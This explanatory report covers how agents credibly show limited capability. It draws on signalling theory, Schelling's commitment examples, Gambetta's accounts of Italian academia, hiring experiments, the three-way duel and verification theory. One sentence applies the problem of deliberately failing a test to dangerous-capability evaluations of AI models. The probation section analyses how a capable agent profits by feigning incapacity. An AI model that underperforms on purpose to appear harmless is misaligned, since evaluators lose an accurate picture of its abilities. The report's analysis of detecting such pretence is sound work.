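# Credible Signals of Limited Capability Between Agents

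## What is a credible signal of limited capability?

A credible signal of limited capability is observable evidence that gives good reason to believe an agent cannot do a certain thing, usually something harmful. The agent may be a person, a company, a state, an animal or a computer program. Capability means what the agent could achieve if it tried, which can differ from what it does and what it wants. Economists and political scientists have studied the subject in hiring and bargaining, biologists have studied it in animal displays, and more recently researchers have run experiments on it with AI agents. Agents usually benefit from looking capable, but this report covers cases where an agent benefits from looking incapable because others will then deal with it.

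A small game shows how that can happen. Two players, Row and Column, have a chance to do business. Column moves first and either engages or stays out. If Column engages, Row either cooperates or exploits.

| What happens | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| Column stays out | 0 | 0 |
| Column engages, Row cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Column engages, Row exploits | 5 | −1 |

Column reasons backwards from Row's choice. If Column engages, Row gets 5 from exploiting and only 3 from cooperating, so Row will exploit and Column will lose 1. Column therefore stays out, and both get 0 when each could have had 3. A promise from Row does not help, because it does not change the payoffs. If Row loses the option to exploit and Column can see this, Column engages, Row cooperates, and each gets 3. Row gains 3 by having fewer options, but only because Column knows the option is gone. Without that knowledge,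 Column would still stay out.

Suppose Column is a merchant who wants to leave goods overnight in the strongroom of Row's warehouse, and Row can exploit Column by taking them. If Row has never had a key to the strongroom, and Column can confirm this with the locksmith, Row is showing a real limit. If Row had the only key and deposited it with a bank until morning, the limit is self-imposed. If Row deposited the key but kept a copy, the limit is fake. Column sees much the same thing that evening in all three cases, because Row appears to have no key. By morning, Column's payoff is 3 if Row never had a key or truly gave it up, and −1 if Row kept a copy.

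Column has to ask different questions in each of the three cases. If the limit is real, Column needs to know what Row is and what it has. If Row imposed the limit on itself, Column needs to know whether Row can undo it. Feigned weakness can imitate either, so Column also has to ask what a capable Row would do to pass for an incapable one. If Row has deposited a key in the bank, it must have had the key before, so Column can't conclude from the deposit that Row was always harmless.

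### What an observer can infer from an act

Game theorists call the private fact about an agent its type. Here the type is whether Row is capable of exploiting. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes the standard framework, in which a sender knows its own type and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal, but not the type, and chooses a response. The receiver starts with a probability for each type and revises these probabilities after seeing the signal.

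Let p be the probability Column assigns to Row being incapable. If Column engages, it gets 3 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, for an expected payoff of 4p − 1. With these payoffs, Column should engage whenever p is above 1/4, even if it thinks Row is probably capable.

Suppose, though, that only one Row in ten is incapable. Engaging is then worth −0.6 to Column, who stays out, and the incapable Rows lose a deal that would have been safe for everyone. They have reason to make themselves known. Say that all of them perform some visible act, and that a fraction q of the capable Rows perform it too. Bayes' rule gives Column's revised probability:

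P(incapable, given the act) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If no capable Row performs the act, q is 0 and the probability rises to 1. This happens in a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types act differently, so the act reveals the type. If every capable Row performs it, q is 1 and the probability falls back to p. This happens in a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which all types act alike, so the act reveals nothing. Kreps and Sobel (1994) point out in *Signalling* that there are also intermediate cases, in which some types may pool while others separate, or a type may randomise between performing the act and not. The act can still be worth heeding when some capable Rows perform it. With p at one in ten, Column does well to engage on seeing the act as long as fewer than a third of capable Rows perform it.

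The simplest thing Row can do is say "I couldn't rob you if I tried." This is cheap talk, a message that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds no one and cannot be checked. Cheap talk fails in a setting like this one because, as Sobel explains, it can inform only if different types of sender want different responses from the receiver. In a job market, every worker wants the higher wage, so if saying something secured it, every worker would say it and employers would stop listening. Both types of Row likewise want Column to engage, and the capable type wants it more, because it stands to gain 5 while the incapable type stands to gain 3.

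Cheap talk can sometimes convey information. Sobel describes a model he developed with Vincent Crawford, in which an adviser always wants a somewhat higher figure than the person taking the advice, say on what a public project should cost. The adviser cannot credibly name an exact figure but can credibly name a range, and the ranges can become finer as the two parties' interests converge. The trust game lacks this partial agreement, because a capable Row that intends to exploit Column wants Column to believe the opposite of the truth.

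So Row needs something other than words. One candidate is a costly signal, an observable act that is informative because it would cost one type more than another. An act that was equally costly for every type would not distinguish between them, at least if they all stood to gain the same from it.

### Spence's job market

The classic model of a costly signal comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In the model, a less able worker produces 1 and a more able worker produces 2. Employers cannot tell them apart when hiring, but they can see how much schooling each worker has. Schooling adds nothing to what a worker produces. Acquiring an amount y of schooling costs a less able worker y and a more able worker y/2, where cost includes effort and time as well as fees.

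Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling, y\*, is able, and that anyone with less is not. They pay 2 to those who reach the mark and 1 to the rest. No worker has any reason to choose an amount other than 0 or y\*, since schooling short of the mark earns nothing and schooling beyond it earns nothing more. The less able stay away if 1 > 2 − y\*, which means that y\* is above 1. The more able go to school if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means that y\* is below 2. Any mark between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employers find their belief confirmed by the people they hire. With the mark at 1.5 the sums are these:

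| | Less able worker | More able worker |
|---|---|---|
| Produces | 1 | 2 |
| Wage less cost, no schooling | 1 | 1 |
| Wage less cost, schooling of 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Spence draws several conclusions from this that matter beyond schools. Infinitely many marks would sort the workers, and a mark of 1.9 sorts them no better than one of 1.1 but wastes more. Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. If the groups are of equal size and nobody signals, employers pay everyone the average product, 1.5. With signalling, the less able get 1, and the more able get less than 1.5 once they have paid for school. The more able can gain only where they are a minority. If they make up a fifth of the workforce, the average wage without signalling is 1.2, so they are better off with the 1.25 in the table.

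The same market also has pooling equilibria. Suppose the groups are again equal in size, and employers believe that anyone with less than 0.4 of schooling is certainly one of the less able, while anyone with 0.4 or more is an average applicant. Everyone then acquires 0.4, because having less would reduce their wage from 1.5 to 1. The requirement is stable and takes real effort to meet, but employers learn nothing from it. A customary show of harmlessness could persist in the same way, with everyone performing it because omitting it would arouse suspicion.

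Spence's model assumes that schooling costs less for people with more ability. He calls this correlation necessary but not sufficient for schooling to signal ability, and gives an example. If schooling came only in amounts of 1 or 3 units, 1 unit would cost little enough for the less able to get it too, and 3 units would cost too much for anyone. Schooling then couldn't separate the two groups, even though it would still cost the more able less.

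The general form of the assumption is the single-crossing condition. Write U(t, s, a) for what a sender of type t gets from sending signal s and receiving response a. In the version that Sobel gives, the condition holds if, for every larger signal s′ > s and every higher type t′ > t,

U(t, s, a) ≤ U(t, s′, a′) implies U(t′, s, a) < U(t′, s′, a′).

Under the single-crossing condition, if a lower type is at least as well off sending a bigger signal and getting the better response it brings, a higher type is strictly better off doing so. In Spence's market, U is the wage minus s/t, where s is schooling and t is 1 or 2. Going from no schooling at a wage of 1 to one unit of schooling at a wage of 2 leaves a less able worker's U at 1 and raises a more able worker's from 1 to 1.5. On a graph with schooling on the horizontal axis and the wage on the vertical axis, a line through the combinations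 that a worker finds equally good has a slope of 1 for the less able worker and 1/2 for the more able one. The condition gets its name because two such lines, one for each type, can cross only once.

Kreps and Sobel apply the condition to used cars, where a warranty can serve as the signal because the owner of a sound car expects to pay for fewer repairs. They also warn that the condition may fail when an established firm keeps its prices low to scare off a newcomer, and that it is not a natural assumption for lawsuits.

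### Turning the model round

The standard theory explains how agents prove high quality, as the workers, car owners and firms in these models all want to do. Showing limited capability requires the reverse, an act that is easier for less capable agents than for more capable ones. Schooling as Spence describes it would not work, because able workers could skip school just as less able workers could, and would save the expense of attending.

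The trust game shows how large the difference in cost must be. Suppose Column will engage only with a Row that performs some act. An incapable Row gains 3 from the deal, so it will perform the act if the cost is below 3. A capable Row gains 5, so the act must cost it more than 5 to deter it. An act that costs an incapable Row 2 and a capable Row 4 fails, even though it costs the capable Row more, because the capable Row still comes out 1 ahead by performing it. This condition is harder to meet than the one in Spence's job market, where both groups gain 1 from passing for able, because in the trust game a capable Row gains more from looking incapable than an incapable Row does.

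As one act of this kind, Row could post a bond of 6 and invite Column's locksmith to search the warehouse, forfeiting the bond if the search turns up a key. A Row without a key loses nothing. A Row with a hidden key gets 5 if the search misses it, and loses the deal and the bond if the search finds it. Hiding a key is not worthwhile if the chance of discovery is above 5/11 (about 45 per cent). So the search need not be very good, provided that the penalty is large and the searcher knows what to look for.

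It is harder to verify that someone lacks a skill than that they lack a key. In an example Sobel uses, a pianist can prove by playing that she is at least at a certain level, but she may be unable to prove that she can't play better, because the listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose.

Spence borrows a distinction from the political scientist Robert Jervis. He reserves the word "signal" for observable characteristics that a person can alter, such as education, and calls those that a person cannot alter "indices". Age is an index, and so is a record of past conduct. A real limit works best as evidence when it is an index. For example, a visitor with no arms cannot be hiding a fist. Self-imposed limits begin as choices, and an agent that adopts one is trying to turn it into something it can no longer alter. A faked limit works only if the observer mistakes an alterable characteristic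 for an index.

### Handicaps, strategic moves and commitment

Biology's version of the costly signal is the handicap principle, which the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. It holds that animals advertise their quality through traits that hamper them. In the stock example, a strong deer grows outsized antlers and so shows that it can survive in spite of them, which a feeble deer could not. Alan Grafen gave the principle a mathematical form in 1990 that closely resembles Spence's model, in which the display is reliable as long as extra display harms a fitter animal proportionately less. The handicap is real, but the observer should infer strength from it. Anyone who sees an agent labouring under a visible handicap therefore has to ask which sort of agent could bear it before concluding that the agent is weak. Biologists have since grown more doubtful of the principle. Later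 models showed that signals can be honest without burdening an honest signaller, even between animals with opposed interests (the bond in the warehouse works the same way). In 2019 Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó found no empirical evidence that selection favours waste and proposed abandoning the principle.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied agents who make themselves weaker on purpose. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that in negotiation "weakness is often strength", because a party that visibly cannot give way leaves the other side to concede. He called such a manoeuvre a strategic move. In *Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) showed that the main kinds, commitments, threats and promises, all work the same way. An agent visibly and irreversibly reduces some of its own payoffs, which changes what the other side expects it to do. In the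 trust game, Row can do this by attaching a penalty of more than 2 to exploiting. With a penalty of 3, exploiting brings Row 2 and cooperating brings 3, so Column can safely engage. Schelling's example is a man who has a bear by the tail and dares not let go. The bear could get free by accepting a penalty for attacking, or by pulling out its own teeth and claws. Either would satisfy the man, but only the second removes a capability, which matters if he has misjudged how much the bear wants to attack. Similarly, if exploiting is worth 9 to Row instead of 5, a penalty of 3 no longer deters it, but Row would still be harmless if it had removed its ability to exploit.

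A commitment is a restriction of one's own future choices that others can see and that is hard to undo. Schelling's essay gives the example of a house buyer. The house is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows it, so the seller would not believe him if he simply declared that he would pay at most $16,000. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. Because the bet makes his limit real, he can prove it more easily than he could a bluff.

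Visibility can be hard to achieve. Schelling observes that communicating a commitment requires communicating evidence of it, and that some channels cannot carry some kinds of evidence. A signed cheque can be sent by post, but nobody can prove over the telephone that a cheque is signed. If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. Similarly, if Row melts down its only key in private, it has made itself harmless, but Column doesn't know this and still stays out.

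A commitment that seems irreversible can sometimes be undone. Schelling notes that the seller could find the third party to the buyer's bet and offer it a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party would do well to accept, because it collects nothing if the sale falls through. Bets with many people are harder to undo because the people are hard to bring together. The credibility of a restriction therefore depends on whether anyone who wants to undo it can, including the agent that adopted it. In Schelling's account, the secret ballot protects voters from bribery and threats because secrecy is compulsory. Bribing or threatening a voter is pointless if he cannot prove how he voted. If secrecy were only a right, a briber or bully could insist that he waive it.

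## Why would anyone trust a less capable agent more?

In the warehouse example, Column trusts a Row without a key because that Row cannot rob it. There are other reasons to prefer a weak partner. A partner with nowhere else to go is less likely to leave, and a weak rival may not be worth attacking.

### The agent cannot exploit you

In the trust game, Row either had the ability to exploit or lacked it. Usually, capability comes in degrees, and the abilities that make a partner useful also make it dangerous. An accountant who knows a firm's books well enough to reduce its taxes also knows them well enough to steal from it. Someone choosing a partner they don't fully trust therefore has to decide how much capability they want that partner to have.

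An example with invented numbers gives a rough answer. Let c stand for the partner's capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The partner's work is worth 10√c to the truster, so the first improvements in capability add more than later ones. With probability p the partner has bad motives, in which case it also does harm of 100c. The truster's expected payoff is

10√c − 100pc.

The payoff is highest where its slope, 5/√c − 100p, equals zero. This happens at a capability of 1/(400p²), or at full capability if the formula gives more than 1. The payoff is negative when c is above 1/(100p²), so the truster should refuse any agent more capable than that.

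| Chance of bad motives | Best capability | Highest capability worth accepting | Payoff at the best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

If one partner in five has bad motives, the truster does best with a partner of capability 0.06 and refuses anyone above 0.25. A fully capable partner would do 10 worth of work and, on average, 20 worth of harm. If only one in fifty has bad motives, the truster prefers full capability. A limit on capability can therefore substitute for confidence in motives, but it leaves the truster with much less value. When one partner in five has bad motives, the best available partner is worth only 1.25, and screening that reduced that share to one in fifty would add 6.75.

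A partial limit is attractive here because harm rises faster than usefulness as capability grows. If usefulness were 10c instead of 10√c, the payoff would be (10 − 100p)c, and the truster would want a fully capable partner if p was below 0.1 and no partner at all if it was above. The example also assumes that p is the same at every level of capability. If weak partners were more often dishonest, perhaps because they had fewer honest ways to make a living, weakness would be less reassuring.

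Limiting only the partner's harmful abilities sacrifices much less of its useful work. Suppose the partner is fully capable at its work but has a limited capability h for doing harm, so the payoff is 10 − 100ph. With p at 0.2 and h at 0.06, the truster gets about 8.75, seven times what the same limit yields when it applies to everything the partner can do. A cleaner who can enter every room in a building but doesn't know the combination to the safe is limited in this way. A person who cooperates out of habit and never works out what cheating would bring may be too. The accountant can't be limited this way, because the same knowledge is needed for doing the job and for doing harm.

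In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), a book about how criminals communicate, the Italian sociologist Diego Gambetta describes a narrow limit of this kind among mafiosi who sell protection to legitimate businesses. A businessman who pays for protection has let a violent man close to his firm and has reason to fear a takeover. He has less to fear from a mafioso who plainly has no idea how to run the firm, because that mafioso will go on taking his fee but needs the owner to keep the business going.

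### The agent cannot leave you

Gambetta compares these mafiosi with the *baroni*, the senior professors who controlled appointments in Italian universities. On his account, a baron supports another's candidate now and expects the same favour in return, possibly years later. No court will enforce such a bargain, so a baron has to judge whether the other will still be around to honour it and will still need to. A good researcher might build a career on research and stop needing favours, which a poor one can't do. In Gambetta's words, the message of displayed incompetence is "I have no strong legs to run anywhere else". He adds that the most powerful barons tended to be among the least distinguished scholars, and that they almost flaunted it in personal contacts.

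The reasoning depends on the outside option, which is what an agent can get if it leaves the relationship. Suppose staying in the network is worth 10 to a professor, returning a favour reduces that by 4, and anyone who refuses has to leave. The professor will return the favour if the remaining 6 is more than the outside option. A professor with no prospects elsewhere has an outside option of 0 and will return the favour, but one with an offer of a chair abroad worth 7 will refuse and leave.

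Incompetence matters here only because it worsens a recruit's outside options, which other things can also do. A brilliant scholar who could not bear to leave Naples would be just as reliable. But if every faction of barons wants incompetent recruits, those recruits can accept offers from rival factions. Incompetence therefore ties them to the corrupt system as a whole, and reassures a particular baron only if the other factions won't accept defectors.

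Gambetta developed a related idea with the philosopher Gloria Origgi. Gambetta and Origgi (2012), in *The LL game*, describe exchanges in which both parties promise high quality, both deliver low quality, and neither minds. In the usual Prisoners' Dilemma, each party would most like to deliver low quality and receive high. In the game they propose, each would rather receive low quality as well. The payoffs they use to illustrate the two games are these:

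| What I deliver and receive | Prisoners' Dilemma | The low-quality game |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver low, receive high | 3 | 2 |
| Deliver low, receive low | 1 | 3 |
| Deliver high, receive high | 2 | 1 |
| Deliver high, receive low | 0 | 0 |

Gambetta and Origgi give two reasons why someone might prefer worse goods, even at the same price. The first is embarrassment, since nobody likes to be the only one who has shirked. The second is that a partner who has delivered high quality can complain about getting low quality in return, whereas a partner who has also cut corners has to keep quiet. In one of their examples, a university in Milan offers a visiting lecturer €900 for 15 hours of teaching, pays €600 six months late, and does not object when the lecturer teaches for 10 hours. If the lecturer had taught all 15, the university would have had something to apologise for.

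People who want such exchanges have to find each other. According to Gambetta and Origgi, the most credible signs of being a safe partner come from people who can only do poor work. Someone who has chosen to do poor work might go back to doing good work under other conditions. In Spence's terms, real incompetence is closer to an index than chosen laziness is. The same logic makes good work suspicious. Gambetta and Origgi quote a baron who told Gambetta that a person who is good at his work must apologise for it.

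Most of the evidence for this comes from the authors' own experience. Each had more than 100 professional dealings with Italian institutions while working abroad, and they estimate that something went wrong in 95 per cent of them. They argue that this many dealings make a representative sample. The mishaps show that low quality was common, but they do not show that the people who supplied it wanted low quality in return, since overwork or bad administration would produce the same mishaps. Stronger evidence is that people who had delivered poor work seemed annoyed rather than apologetic when the authors complained. This suggests a norm, although people often react to complaints this way.

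### Does incompetence win promotion in Italy?

Gambetta's account of the professors is likewise an interpretation. He observed their behavior and inferred how it might benefit them, but he did not measure whether displaying incompetence wins support. A direct test would compare candidates with equally good connections to see whether the weaker scholars do better. Some of the available data on Italian promotions come close to this.

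In 2008, Italian universities opened competitions for 1,232 associate professorships after three years without hiring anyone. Abramo (2015), in *The determinants of academic career advancement*, found that a candidate's success depended mainly on how many years they had spent at the same university as the president of the selection committee, and less on scientific merit. Having done research with the president also raised the chance of success considerably. These results are what one would expect if academics traded favours. They don't show that incompetence helps, because committees would promote insiders over better outsiders whether they ignored merit or held it against candidates.

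What the winners did next tells against the idea that committees preferred bad researchers. Abramo, D'Angelo and Rosati (2014), in *Career advancement and scientific performance in universities*, compared publications in the hard sciences over the three years after the competitions. The new associate professors were on average more productive than those already in post. The incumbents set a low bar, since about one in six of all hard-science professors in Italy had published nothing in the main international index between 2004 and 2008. Some losing candidates also went on to outperform the winners, and some winners produced nothing at all. The selection was clearly poor, but if incompetence had been a strong advantage, the winners should have looked worse than this. (Publications are also an incomplete measure, as *An assessment of the first "scientific accreditation" for university appointments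 in Italy* (2018) acknowledges, because a good professor may have other merits.)

Besides attracting favours, connections may more innocently give evaluators information about candidates. A committee president who has worked near a candidate for ten years knows things that a list of publications leaves out. *Promotion through Connections* (2017) tries to separate the two effects using data from Spain and Italy and from Chinese politics. If evaluators have private information about the candidates they know, their decisions about those candidates should look more random to an outsider who sees only the public record. The paper finds evidence that connections may both convey information and attract favours.

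If Gambetta is right that weak professors hold power and want weak allies, weaker committees should select weaker candidates. Italy now requires candidates for promotion to pass a national evaluation by committees drawn largely at random, which allows a fair comparison. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, studied about 680 of these committees. Replacing an average evaluator with one whose publication record was one standard deviation stronger lowered the pass rate by 1.5 percentage points from 37 per cent. The candidates who did pass at the first of the two ranks were about one percentage point more likely to become full professors within ten years, against an average of 17 per cent. Weaker evaluators therefore choose somewhat worse, but this may be because they are worse judges rather than because they want weak allies. The better-published evaluators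 gave more weight to the impact of a candidate's work and less to its quantity. In the older competitions, Abramo found that the committee's scientific quality had a negligible effect on the outcome.

In a 2008 reform, Italy switched to drawing committee members by lot. If advance bargains between barons had been the main obstacle for good candidates, this should have helped them. Checchi, De Poli and Rettore (2017), in *Does random selection of commissioners improve the quality of selected candidates?*, found that it did not reduce the advantage of being an insider. Senato della Repubblica's *An investigation in the Italian Academia*, on the same reform, adds that candidates' scientific quality counted for no more than before. A professor drawn by lot can still owe favours, so this is only mild evidence against the bargain theory. The promotion data support Gambetta's picture of insiders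 looking after insiders. His more striking claim, that incompetence itself earns trust, remains plausible but untested.

### Ministers and job applicants

Rulers face a version of the barons' problem, because a minister who joins the ruler's enemies can bring the ruler down. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a competent minister is better at telling which plots against the ruler will succeed. That makes the minister useful but also dangerous, because he can tell when it is safe to join a plot.

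Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all plots against a ruler succeed. A minister who joins a successful plot gains 4, one who joins a failed plot loses 10, and one who stays loyal gets 0. A competent minister can tell which plots will succeed and joins those, so he betrays the ruler half the time. An incompetent minister cannot tell the plots apart, so joining one is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 to him, and he stays loyal. He is as unscrupulous as the competent minister and has the same opportunities, but he doesn't know when to act. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak and vulnerable ones, will give up competence to get loyalty.

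The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits them with the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. A later model by Egorov and Sonin adds a feedback loop. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes of losing power, so the ruler puts more weight on loyalty, which leads to worse advice and worse decisions. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) is closer to Gambetta's reasoning because it makes a subordinate's loyalty depend on what he could expect elsewhere. These models show that a ruler could have a reason to prefer incompetent subordinates, but they don't measure how often rulers act on it. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the 2011 paper a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

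Experiments on hiring test the idea more directly. In *Too Good to Hire?* (2020), Roman Galperin, Oliver Hahl, Adina Sterling and Jerry Guo asked people with hiring experience to assess candidates for a corporate finance job. Both candidates had done the same kind of work. According to the trade magazine HRM, one had managed a team of ten and supported deals worth $1.5 billion, while the other had managed a team of two and supported deals worth $15 million. The participants recognised that the first candidate was more capable but, on the whole, preferred to hire the second.

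The researchers then checked whether doubts about commitment were the cause. Each of 212 participants saw only one candidate and was told the candidate had scored 75 on a company assessment, where 60 was enough for the job. Half were told that the assessment predicted ability, and half that it predicted commitment, including whether the candidate would stay, be motivated and work well with others. The researchers also told participants not to worry about negotiating the offer, so that fear of a refusal would not affect the results.

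On seven-point scales, participants rated the more impressive candidate's capability at 5.86 and the other's at 4.99. The information about commitment raised commitment ratings from 4.51 to 5.44. Participants were more willing to make an offer to the less impressive candidate when they lacked this information, and to the more impressive one when they had it. Either difference in willingness would arise by chance about one time in a thousand, or less.

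This is good evidence that employers can count capability against an applicant because of what they infer from it. It is less clear that they mainly fear the applicant will leave, because the assessment was evidence that the applicant was motivated as well as likely to stay, and the managers also believed that highly capable people cared less about the organisation's mission. The inference also depends on the candidate's gender. *He's Overqualified, She's Highly Committed* (Campbell and Hahl, 2022) reports experiments with 508 participants in which managers expected overqualified men to leave as soon as something better came along. They did not expect this of overqualified women, partly because they assumed that women value relationships more.

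The result may also be fragile. A smaller 2021 repeat of the second experiment, with 137 participants recruited online, did not reproduce it. The more impressive candidate came out slightly ahead whether or not participants heard about commitment, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the participants rated the two candidates' capability almost equally, at 6.08 and 5.86, so they may not have seen the more impressive one as too good for the job.

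### The agent is not worth attacking

A well-known puzzle shows how a weak agent can be safer than a strong one. Three people, A, B and C, fight a duel. A always hits, B hits 80 per cent of the time and C hits 50 per cent of the time. They draw lots for the order, then take turns firing single shots until only one is alive. Everyone knows how well the others shoot.

A should aim at B. If A kills B, C shoots next and A survives half the time. If A kills C instead, B shoots next and A survives only a fifth of the time. B should aim at A, because killing C would leave B facing an opponent who never misses. C does best to miss on purpose while A and B are both alive. If C killed A, B would shoot next and C would survive only 11 per cent of the time. If C killed B, A would certainly kill C.

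So A and B fight each other first. Half the time A has the first effective shot and wins. Otherwise B fires first, and A survives only if B misses. A therefore wins with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and B wins with probability 0.4. C then has the first shot at whoever is left. C wins with probability 1/2 against A and 5/9 against B, because B and C may both miss and C then fires again. C's overall chance of surviving is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 5/9, or 52.2 per cent.

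| Shooter | Accuracy | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 17.8% |
| C | 50% | 52.2% |

Better aim would make C less likely to survive. If C's accuracy rose to 90 per cent, A and C would aim at each other, and B would become the one who could miss with little risk. C's chance of surviving would fall to about 8 per cent, and B's would rise to about 81 per cent.

A and B leave C armed because each sees the other as the more urgent threat, not because they trust C's intentions. This gives C the first shot at the survivor. C is safe only while both stronger rivals are alive. C's safety also depends on the others knowing that C is a poor shot, which gives a better shot a motive to pretend to be a poor one. Firms that enter a market and stay small may escape retaliation for a similar reason, if driving them out would cost the established firm more than it would gain.

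Something like this happens among lazuli buntings, small North American songbirds. In their first breeding season, males vary from dull brown to nearly as bright as older males. Erick Greene and colleagues, in *Disruptive sexual selection for plumage coloration in a passerine bird* (2000), found that the dullest and the brightest of these young males were more likely than those in between to get good territories, find mates and father offspring. The researchers attributed this pattern to older males, who were less aggressive towards dull yearlings than towards brighter ones and let the dull ones settle on good territories nearby.

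The older males avoided the effort of a fight, and genetic paternity tests indicated that they also gained from having dull neighbours, who were weak competitors for females, including the dull males' own mates. The dull yearlings did better than they would have on poor territory. As in the duel, males in the middle did worst, because they were threatening enough to be attacked but too weak to hold their own. The parallel is limited because a bunting does not need to calculate anything for this to work, and a dull yearling is weak at competing for mates but not necessarily at fighting. The yearling also cannot change its feathers at will, so an older male runs little risk of being deceived within the season.

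### But don't people want competent partners?

People usually choose partners for their competence. A patient wants a skilled surgeon, and Column would have no use for a warehouse keeper who let the goods get wet. The earlier example with a capability c allows for this, since a partner with no capability is worth nothing there. A weak partner is preferable only to a strong one whose motives are in doubt. In the hiring experiments, even the less impressive candidate was qualified and had a record of closing deals, so the managers were turning down capability beyond what the job needed.

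The type of work also matters. Gambetta and Origgi accept that the low-quality exchanges they describe cannot arise where poor work fails outright, as when a heating system doesn't heat or a surgeon operates on the wrong limb. They expect such exchanges where quality can slip without visible failure, as in teaching, committee work and academic papers. A ruler can likewise tolerate a bad minister for years, because much of the harm falls on others.

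The preference for a less capable candidate also depends on whether employers can get reassurance another way. Once managers had evidence of commitment, they wanted the more capable candidate, so they had not disliked capability itself. Such evidence is harder to get outside the laboratory. Greve (2019), in *Hire the Second Best! When the Expert Looks Suspicious*, suggests that a very capable applicant could talk more about the organisation's mission than about pay, or mention having declined other offers, but warns that an employer may dismiss all this as empty talk. Declined offers are the more credible signal because an employer can sometimes verify them, whereas any applicant can claim enthusiasm for the mission.

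## How can an agent show that it is unable to do something?

An agent can prove that it is able to do something by doing it once. It can't prove that it is unable by failing, because it may be failing on purpose, like the pianist in Sobel's example.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, give a simple example. Someone has one desirable good to give away and one pass–fail test. Able agents pass if they try, and unable agents always fail. Giving the good to whoever passes ensures that only able agents get it. Giving it to whoever fails does not reserve it for the unable, because able agents will then fail on purpose. When the good is Column's trust, a test of skill therefore can't reserve it for the unskilled. (Developers who test AI models for dangerous abilities face the same difficulty.)

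### Lies that work in only one direction

Economists call information partially verifiable if an agent can misrepresent it in some ways but not in others. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, modeled this by letting the messages an agent can send depend on its true type. An agent of any type can send every message under cheap talk, but only the true one under perfect proof. Claims about capability fall in between, because an agent can understate its capability but can't overstate it.

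Suppose Column grades capability from 0 to 10, and an agent that claims a grade has to perform a task of that difficulty. An agent of grade 7 can claim any grade up to 7, but not 8. Let T(c) be the amount of trust that Column gives to an agent claiming grade c. If every agent wants as much trust as possible, an agent of grade c will tell the truth only if

T(c) ≥ T(c′) for every lower grade c′.

If Column relies only on claims and tests, it can't give less capable agents more trust. If it trusted grade 3 more than grade 7, agents of grade 7 would claim to be grade 3. Column can only trust all grades equally or trust the more capable grades more.

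Column cannot do better with a rule that allows for some lying. Theorists usually show this with the revelation principle, by which whatever a rule can achieve when agents lie, some other rule can achieve when they tell the truth. Green and Laffont showed that the principle can fail under partial verifiability, but that it survives if, whenever A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A can also pass for C. Capability grades meet this condition, because an agent that can pass for grade 5 can also pass for any grade below 5.

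Ball and Kattwinkel adapt an example from Green and Laffont in which the ability to imitate is not transitive. Type 1 can pass only for type 2, type 2 only for type 3, and type 3 only for type 1. A good can be given to types 1 and 2 alone by giving it to anyone who is, or passes for, type 2. Type 1 must then lie to get the good, because if it could get the good by telling the truth, type 3 could get it too by posing as type 1.

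Other settings have the same one-sided limit. In *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020), an agent can hide evidence but not fabricate it, so it can undersell a project but can't oversell it. The person choosing the project has no direct way to deter underselling. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends the revelation principle under partial verification to repeated dealings in settings with AI agents. The proof relies on a consistency condition similar to Green and Laffont's. Under this condition, a type that can claim to be another must also be able to send any message the other type could send.

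### Making pretence expensive

An agent can't show that it is unable to do something by saying so or by failing a test, because a capable agent could do the same and lose nothing by it. An agent that really is unable needs a signal that is harder for more capable agents to send. This is the reverse of schooling in Spence's model, which is easier for more able workers. The single-crossing condition still applies if the least capable agents are treated as the highest type.

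An agent can signal that it lacks an ability mainly by going without what the ability would earn, since only an agent that has the ability loses anything by this. Most other acts are at least as easy for capable agents, so performing them is not evidence of inability.

Suppose Column puts Row on probation. In each round, Row has an opportunity worth 8 to an agent able to exploit it. If Row takes the opportunity, Column sees this and never trusts Row. Over n rounds, a capable Row that pretends to be incapable forgoes 8n, while an incapable Row forgoes nothing. If false trust is worth 40 to the capable Row, pretending benefits it if probation lasts fewer than five rounds, and it breaks even at five. Column therefore needs at least six rounds to make pretending a net loss. If false trust is worth 400, Column needs at least 51.

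| Rounds of probation | Capable agent forgoes | Profit from pretending if trust is worth 40 | Profit from pretending if trust is worth 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 392 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 360 |
| 6 | 48 | −8 | 352 |
| 50 | 400 | −360 | 0 |
| 51 | 408 | −368 | −8 |

This calculation ignores discounting. An impatient capable agent would give up sooner, because the sacrifice comes first and the reward comes later.

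The length of the probation must grow in proportion to what the agent could gain afterwards, so a clean record in small matters does not justify trusting the agent with large ones. A bookkeeper who has passed up six chances to steal £8 may be unable to steal, or honest, or waiting for a chance to steal more than £48. Column could shorten the probation by offering bigger temptations. If each opportunity were worth 80, six rounds would be enough even if false trust were worth 400. But Column would then risk ten times as much in each round.

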